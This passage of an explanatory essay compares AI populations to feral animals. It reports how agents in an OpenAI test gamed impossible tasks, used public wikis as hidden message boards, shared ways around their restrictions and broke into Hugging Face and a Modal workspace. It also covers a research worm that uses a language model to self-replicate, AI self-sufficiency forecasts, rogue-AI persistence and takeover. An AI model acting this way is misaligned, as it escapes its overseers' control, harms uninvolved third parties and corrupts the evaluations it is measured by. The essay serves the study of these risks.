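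new copies per copy = attempts × success rate

At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need just over three attempts on average to replace itself, compared with about 17 at 6%. Palisade built a public simulator that extrapolates from the test to the real world, but it assumes the same success rates. Most real computers are better protected, so copies would need more attempts and would have to go unnoticed for longer.

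### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploited. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

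The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let each run continue for seven days without human help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a new copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified a flaw.)

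Only 306 of 954 attacks, about one in three, produced a new copy of the worm. It still spread widely because other copies tried again on machines where earlier attacks had failed. Copies also shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that two would not attack the same machine at once.

The worm is the closest thing so far to an AI population that lives off stolen compute, but the main runs did not fully test that. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for many simultaneous experiments, so they ran the model for every copy on a shared pool that they supplied. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed and started both its model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Spreading and running its own model have therefore each worked separately, but nobody has shown the worm spreading through a whole network using only GPUs it had seized.

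Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, so copies on the other 28 had to send their queries to other machines. If defenders shut down all the machines that ran the model, the remaining copies could no longer plan attacks. The dependent fraction for those few machines would be 1, even though they were a small part of the network. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, since the remaining copies could share the remaining GPUs, but that can't be true of a subset that includes every machine running the model.

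The experiment also measured births without deaths. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, none had defensive software, and nobody cleaned up infected machines. Going from one copy to about 21 in a week is an average growth of 55% a day:

21.4^(1/7) ≈ 1.55

At that rate, defenders would have to remove more than 35% of the copies (1 − 1/1.55) each day to shrink the population. This is only a rough guide, because the worm spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets. A much lower removal rate might be enough in a network where most machines were secure. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal would probably add one.

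Guan and colleagues describe the worm as using compromised machines "parasitically". The word fits the worm better than it fits pigeons or dump dogs, because the worm takes processing time and electricity directly from the machines' owners and gives nothing in return.

### Message boards on the open web

In September 2026, researchers reported that AI agents had been using a German wiki for programmers as a message board. The site, DseWiki, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages in six weeks under 3,700 names. Other reports put the number at 15,000 to 17,000.

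The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

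When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. The moderator was removing only messages, so the backups don't show a population resisting its own removal. The agents were almost certainly running on computers that OpenAI owned or rented, and they depended on those computers as animals depend on food. If the wiki had closed, the agents would have kept running and could have posted elsewhere. If OpenAI had ended its tests, they would all have stopped, however many pages survived.

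The agents did post elsewhere. For *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman spoke to several groups of investigators, whose highest count was 23 additional sites. The investigators searched for usernames and text that matched those on the wiki. They think that OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post, and that the agents found old sites where unusual requests could leave a message. The reporters say the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

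The counts are uncertain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most finds consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company. One of the better-documented sites is a high school chemistry wiki, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July.

Some agents also searched the web for access keys that people had carelessly left in public. These keys work like passwords for software, and the agents used them to download public crime statistics from an FBI site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). This is the closest parallel to scavenging in any of these cases. But the keys gave the agents data, not compute, and the service that issued them could have ended that access by cancelling them.

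### The attack on Hugging Face

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software, and they found they could leave each other messages in it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message dates from 12 May, during training. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents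 had a new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They also took over a customer's rented workspace at the cloud company Modal and used it to reach the internet and launch attacks.

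The attack lost most of its agents early on 12 July, when a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something external ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest and had Modal close off the hijacked workspace. Some of the remaining agents found that their stolen passwords no longer worked and decided to wait.

The agents were still active inside OpenAI after this, and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, after a security alert, and then locked away the weights of the main model involved. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

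In the arrivals model, the agents on the board were a sink population. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in batches, some of them found the board, and each one stopped when its allotted compute ran out or its run ended. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes agents starting new copies of themselves. All the newcomers came from OpenAI, so if it had stopped launching agents, their number would have fallen to zero.

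But the messages could outlast the agents that wrote them, so new arrivals could continue a project after all its original members had gone. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more compute left, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. METR also found that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted a method the first group had used for signing messages. To end such a project, a developer may have to erase the records as well as stop the agents. Even that failed in early July, because the next agents built a new board within days.

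### Whether these agents were "rogue"

Some critics object to calling a system "rogue" when it was pursuing a task people had given it. As Common Dreams reported in July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the term confuses autonomy with "faulty reward functions" in a system that was doing what it had been "directed and given access to do". Helmut Leitner, who hosts the German wiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that the AI had merely done what it was created to do, and that responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind it.

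The objection is largely right about motive. OpenAI's explanation is that training had rewarded cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Neither incident shows any sign that the agents wanted to escape or survive for its own sake. Leitner is also right that calling the agents rogue does not excuse the company that ran them.

But Khlaaf commented before the detailed investigations, which cast doubt on the part about access. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face. METR found that the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in the test software, and that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some refused to take part for that reason.

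If "rogue" means acting outside the control of those responsible, the agents were rogue for as long as OpenAI did not know what they were doing or had not stopped them. But they were never independent of the company, much like a dog that steals from a neighbour's kitchen but still goes home to be fed.

### Brief use and lasting populations

The cases differ in whether the agents made new copies and in who kept the models running:

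| Case | Who ran the models | New copies | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade test | Researchers at first, then the computers that agents had broken into | Yes, on instruction | Short trials |
| Toronto worm | Researchers, except in the separate GPU test | About 20 per run | 7 days per run |
| German wiki | Almost certainly OpenAI | None reported | About six weeks of messages |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | None reported | A few days, although message boards existed from May |

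In the two incidents outside tests, agents that their developer was already running briefly used other people's systems. The wiki messages span six weeks, but a series of short-lived agents could have produced them, so we can't infer how long any agent lasted. The worm came closer to a self-sustaining population because its copies made further copies, but a week without removals is too easy a test of whether it could sustain itself.

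A lasting population would most likely use an open-weight model, because its copies wouldn't need a company's hosted service and no developer could stop them all by restricting access to the weights. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models in the Hugging Face incident. The copies would still run on machines that people power and repair, so they would be commensal or parasitic, and far from self-sufficient.

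Researchers could test how close we are to such a population by changing the Toronto experiment. The worm would run its model only on GPUs it had seized, in a network where most machines are secure and defenders regularly clean the infected ones. If the number of copies held steady for several months, the worm would be replacing copies as fast as it lost them. The researchers could then shut down the machines with GPUs and see whether the remaining copies found other GPUs before they all stopped running.

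## Whether AI systems could persist without people

Even a worm that ran only on GPUs it had seized would need people to run the power stations and make new chips. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, which could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would include the chips, factories, power plants and robots that keep the systems running.

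This is the removal test applied to machines. No existing AI system would pass, so the dependent fraction of today's AI population is 1. Cotra's definition is stricter than an ecologist's would be, because it requires the AI population to keep growing until it reaches physical limits. The goats of Pinta would have stopped increasing when they ran short of plants, but they would still have been independent of people. An AI population that stayed the same size for a thousand years without people would pass the removal test but fail Cotra's definition.

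### What the machines would have to do

Robots would have to run and repair the power plants and maintain the data centers. The AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware for a while by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require new chips. To make them, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers. In the long run, the AIs would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect their equipment from rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

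The ability to do people's work would not be enough for an AI to persist without them. Suppose an AI could run a country's power stations by controlling robots, but few robots exist and people still do the repairs. If those people died, the AI might lose power before it could build enough robots. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition requires more than ability, because she expects companies to automate each step soon after AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

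### How long machines would run unattended

An AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too, according to a post by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. People run the power grid and make its spare parts, and the GPUs that AI runs on last only about five to seven years.

But these supplies would fail at different speeds. Solar panels can work for years with little attention, and warehouses hold unused chips. An AI population with a few robots might last for years, just as rangeland goats could keep drinking from a dam after the farmers left. That would show only that the equipment was durable, not that the machines could replace it.

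A simple formula gives the number of GPUs that a steady rate of production can maintain:

GPUs in service = GPUs made per year × average life in years

If GPUs last six years, keeping a million in service takes about 167,000 new ones a year. If factories without people could make only 50,000 a year, the number in service would settle at 300,000, and the dependent fraction would be 0.7. The AI systems would also have to replace everything else that wears out. If they could make GPUs but no parts for power stations, all the GPUs would eventually stop running.

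In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to independence into three milestones. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because removing the people would cut output by 100%. Removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%. These losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines work together.

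Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy at AI research and may already have reached it. AI is further from running the whole chain of mines, factories and power plants, and an AI that designs better AI would still stop running if nobody repaired the generator that powers it.

### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She debated this with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, which Asterisk magazine ran in 2026. Lee thought the chance of it happening within twenty years was less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

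Lee's caution comes from writing about robots. Six years earlier, he had thought that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots were about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they seemed to need no major breakthrough in hardware. Ten years ago, the driverless taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

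These are fair precedents for how slowly machines spread, but may be less useful for predicting what happens if AI does most of the engineering. Cotra's forecast assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence and simultaneous automation of software and physical work.

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make humanoid robots and that the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software that controls them. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record the touch signals robots would have to learn from. One reply is that robots could use other sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what cameras miss.

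*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a 2026 report by Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI, provides some evidence for Cotra's view. It cites the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots did high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

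To test whether bodies or software limit today's robots, researchers could have skilled mechanics operate them by remote control. If the mechanics could repair a pump, the robots' bodies would be good enough for that job. If they couldn't, better software might not help until the robots' hands improved.

### Making enough robots and keeping them working

Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months since 2022. To reach 100 million a year, output would have to double another 12.6 times:

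log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 12.6

The date therefore depends heavily on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Years from 2025 to 100 million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 |
| 9 months | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 12.6 |
| 2 years | 25.2 |

The six-month rate fits Cotra's forecast and the two-year rate is closer to Lee's. Denain and Rivière doubt that the six-month rate is a reliable guide, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

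Counts of humanoid robot shipments for 2026 show continued growth but differ on how much. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives just over 22,000 for the first half of the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint Research's count of over 38,000 for the first nine months, including 16,000 in the third quarter. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, which matches Yu's figure.

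The supply of parts could limit the production of humanoid robots before demand does. Humanoids need reducers, which are gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and each humanoid needs about six, so current supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect the supply to expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

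Robot production also still depends on people. The report's figures imply that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, although the researchers left out the effect of robots building other robots.

Lee worries about repair as much as production. If a motor in each robot's elbow wore out after a week, a million robots would need 52 million repairs a year. If each robot lasted ten years, they would need only 100,000 replacements a year. Heavy losses can cancel out high production, just as a high death rate can cancel out a high birth rate among the dogs of Abruzzo, and shipment figures don't count the losses. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, also considers reliability and cost the industry's next test, now that factories are starting to produce humanoids in large numbers.

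### Tacit knowledge and the last 1% of the work

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that engineers have never written down much of what they know, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. AI Impacts similarly notes that organisations have found it hard to copy this expertise from each other.

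Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that capable AIs could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. If companies do this, Lee's thought experiment doesn't apply, because his newcomers have never worked in the factories they arrive at, while Cotra's AIs would already have been running them when the people died. The AIs would lack tacit knowledge only for the jobs that people were still doing.

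How many jobs that would be depends largely on profit. Collier suggested that chip factories that run themselves would be very valuable. Lee wasn't sure, because most routine work there is probably already automated and the remaining staff are needed to fix machines. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so they will push hard for more factories. Collier added that the United States lacks trained people to staff them.

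But this pressure may weaken before machines can do everything. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Automating 99% may be almost as good for a business as automating everything, but in the removal test it can be no better than automating nothing. If making a chip takes 1,000 essential steps and machines can do only 999 of them, no chips can be made once the people are gone. This is a good reason to expect self-sufficiency to take longer than progress in automation would suggest, especially in mines and among minor suppliers, where automating is less profitable.

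Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work. A robot that can handle unfamiliar tasks could do this work in thousands of workplaces without a separate engineering project for each. She also thinks AI might bypass today's factories by directing people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find some way to persist without people, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

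### AI that needs only some people

AI could need a limited number of human workers for a long period before it becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra described a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population going, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is so scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, someone has to be at that mine.

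Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the AI population today. Her figure doesn't come from a count, and she would like researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how the number of essential workers changes.

The dependent fraction would be 1 whether AI needed a thousand workers or ten million, since it would stop running without them. The number still matters for safety, because an AI that might be able to bribe, threaten or persuade a thousand people would find it much harder to do so with ten million in dozens of countries.

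### Surviving at the margins

A rogue AI might also last a long time without being self-sufficient, by running unnoticed on computers that people maintain. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this would be.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares an AI that can copy itself and adapt to an endemic virus. A copy that earns more than it spends on renting compute can pay for more copies. Growth would probably level off, but people might never remove the last copies. Anyone could download the weights again, copies could lie dormant on private computers, and the AI could spread again if it survived in just one place.

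The essay also predicts that natural selection would make the population worse over time, because copies that hid or resisted shutdown would outlast the others. It gives a 60% chance that an AI able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would start an irreversible process in which people gradually lose control.

Critics expect such an AI to remain weak. It would have to keep evading people trying to find it, and the more money and compute it used, the easier it would be to find. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' systems while using far less compute. Those companies would be running millions of other AIs on important work, including AI research, and a misaligned AI doing that work could do more harm than one hiding on rented computers.

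Defenders of the virus comparison reply that GPUs are scattered around the world and often easy to buy or rent. A rogue AI could split into many separate groups, as insurgents and hackers do, and might steal better models instead of developing its own. Governments might not try hard to remove an AI that caused little trouble.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because people could fail to eradicate a rogue AI even if it never became powerful. Basel, similarly, shot pigeons for decades without getting rid of them. The critics are more persuasive about whether a rogue AI could become powerful, as long as AI companies keep improving their systems. If governments paused AI development, an AI in hiding would have more time to catch up, although a government strong enough to enforce a pause could probably also restrict the AI's access to compute.

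The argument from natural selection is weaker than it first appears, because selection needs copies that differ, and copying a file of weights normally produces an identical file. Copies could still differ in their instructions or notes, and an AI could retrain its own weights if it had enough compute. Otherwise, most improvements would come from people releasing better open-weight models, so the AI population would depend on people for new models as well as electricity.

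### Where the animal comparison fails

Comparing AI systems to feral goats understates how hard it would be for AI to persist without people. Goats on an uninhabited island return to the way of life of their wild ancestors, but AI systems have no such past to return to, because they have always run on machines that people built and powered. Even goats usually died out when people released them on the Auckland Islands, and an AI population would have to maintain a much longer chain of supplies, which no AI has ever done without people.

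In another respect, the comparison with animals makes persisting without people look too hard. The dogs at the Mexico City dump will never learn to produce or deliver the food they eat there, but capable AI might learn to run power stations and chip factories, and companies have a financial reason to help it do so. An animal population usually becomes less dependent by moving to a better place or evolving over generations, whereas AI's dependent fraction could fall from 1 to nearly 0 within a few years as companies installed robots. We therefore can't infer from AI's complete dependence on people today how long that dependence will last.

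The comparison also assumes that people will react to rogue AI as they do to pigeons. Cities tolerate pigeons because they do little harm and removing them all would be expensive. People would try much harder to remove an AI that attacked hospitals. But they might not notice one that did useful work under a false name and paid for its compute, or they might decide that it was not worth pursuing.

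### Whether dependence means control

Controlling an AI by withdrawing something it needs is harder if people need that thing too. A city can reduce its pigeon population by limiting food, with little disruption to residents. An AI spread across the world's computers would be harder to cut off, because people depend on the same electricity and networks.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures that the United States might take by itself. One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 km², so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

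15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The pulses could wreck power grids but leave computers inside buildings undamaged, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably not work completely. Another option he considers, releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, remains speculative. He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable.

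Vermeer chose extreme measures for an extreme case and left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. If a rogue AI were running in one known building, cutting the power there would harm few people. An AI's dependence on people therefore gives them more control early on, while it is running in a few places they can identify.

Officials may not be ready to use even that control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, AI agents had spread through robots, vehicles, and water and power systems worldwide. The players doubted that the government could shut down the infected systems, and wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first. They also expected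 their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects. The exercises can't show what would happen in a real crisis, but they suggest that the government has no ready plan for cutting off a rogue AI.

AI systems' dependence on people protects people better against extinction than against losing power. Cotra points out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer also lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support.

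AI Impacts adds that an AI would have to test whether it could make chips and run a power grid before relying on those skills, and people would probably notice the tests. But this protects people only if the AI cares about its long-term survival and correctly judges what it needs. An AI without long-term goals might destroy both people and itself.

An AI that needs people alive would not necessarily obey them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while depending on human labour. A landowner can rely on farm workers for every meal and still have power over them, because each worker needs the wages and one worker's refusal to work would change little. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do. The AIs could then hire or threaten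 the workers they needed.

People may also come to depend on AI, whereas a city could lose all its pigeons and carry on as before. At Cotra's parity milestone, removing the AIs from an industry would do more damage than removing the people. If the industry were farming or electricity, people could still shut down the AIs, but they might go hungry or lose power.
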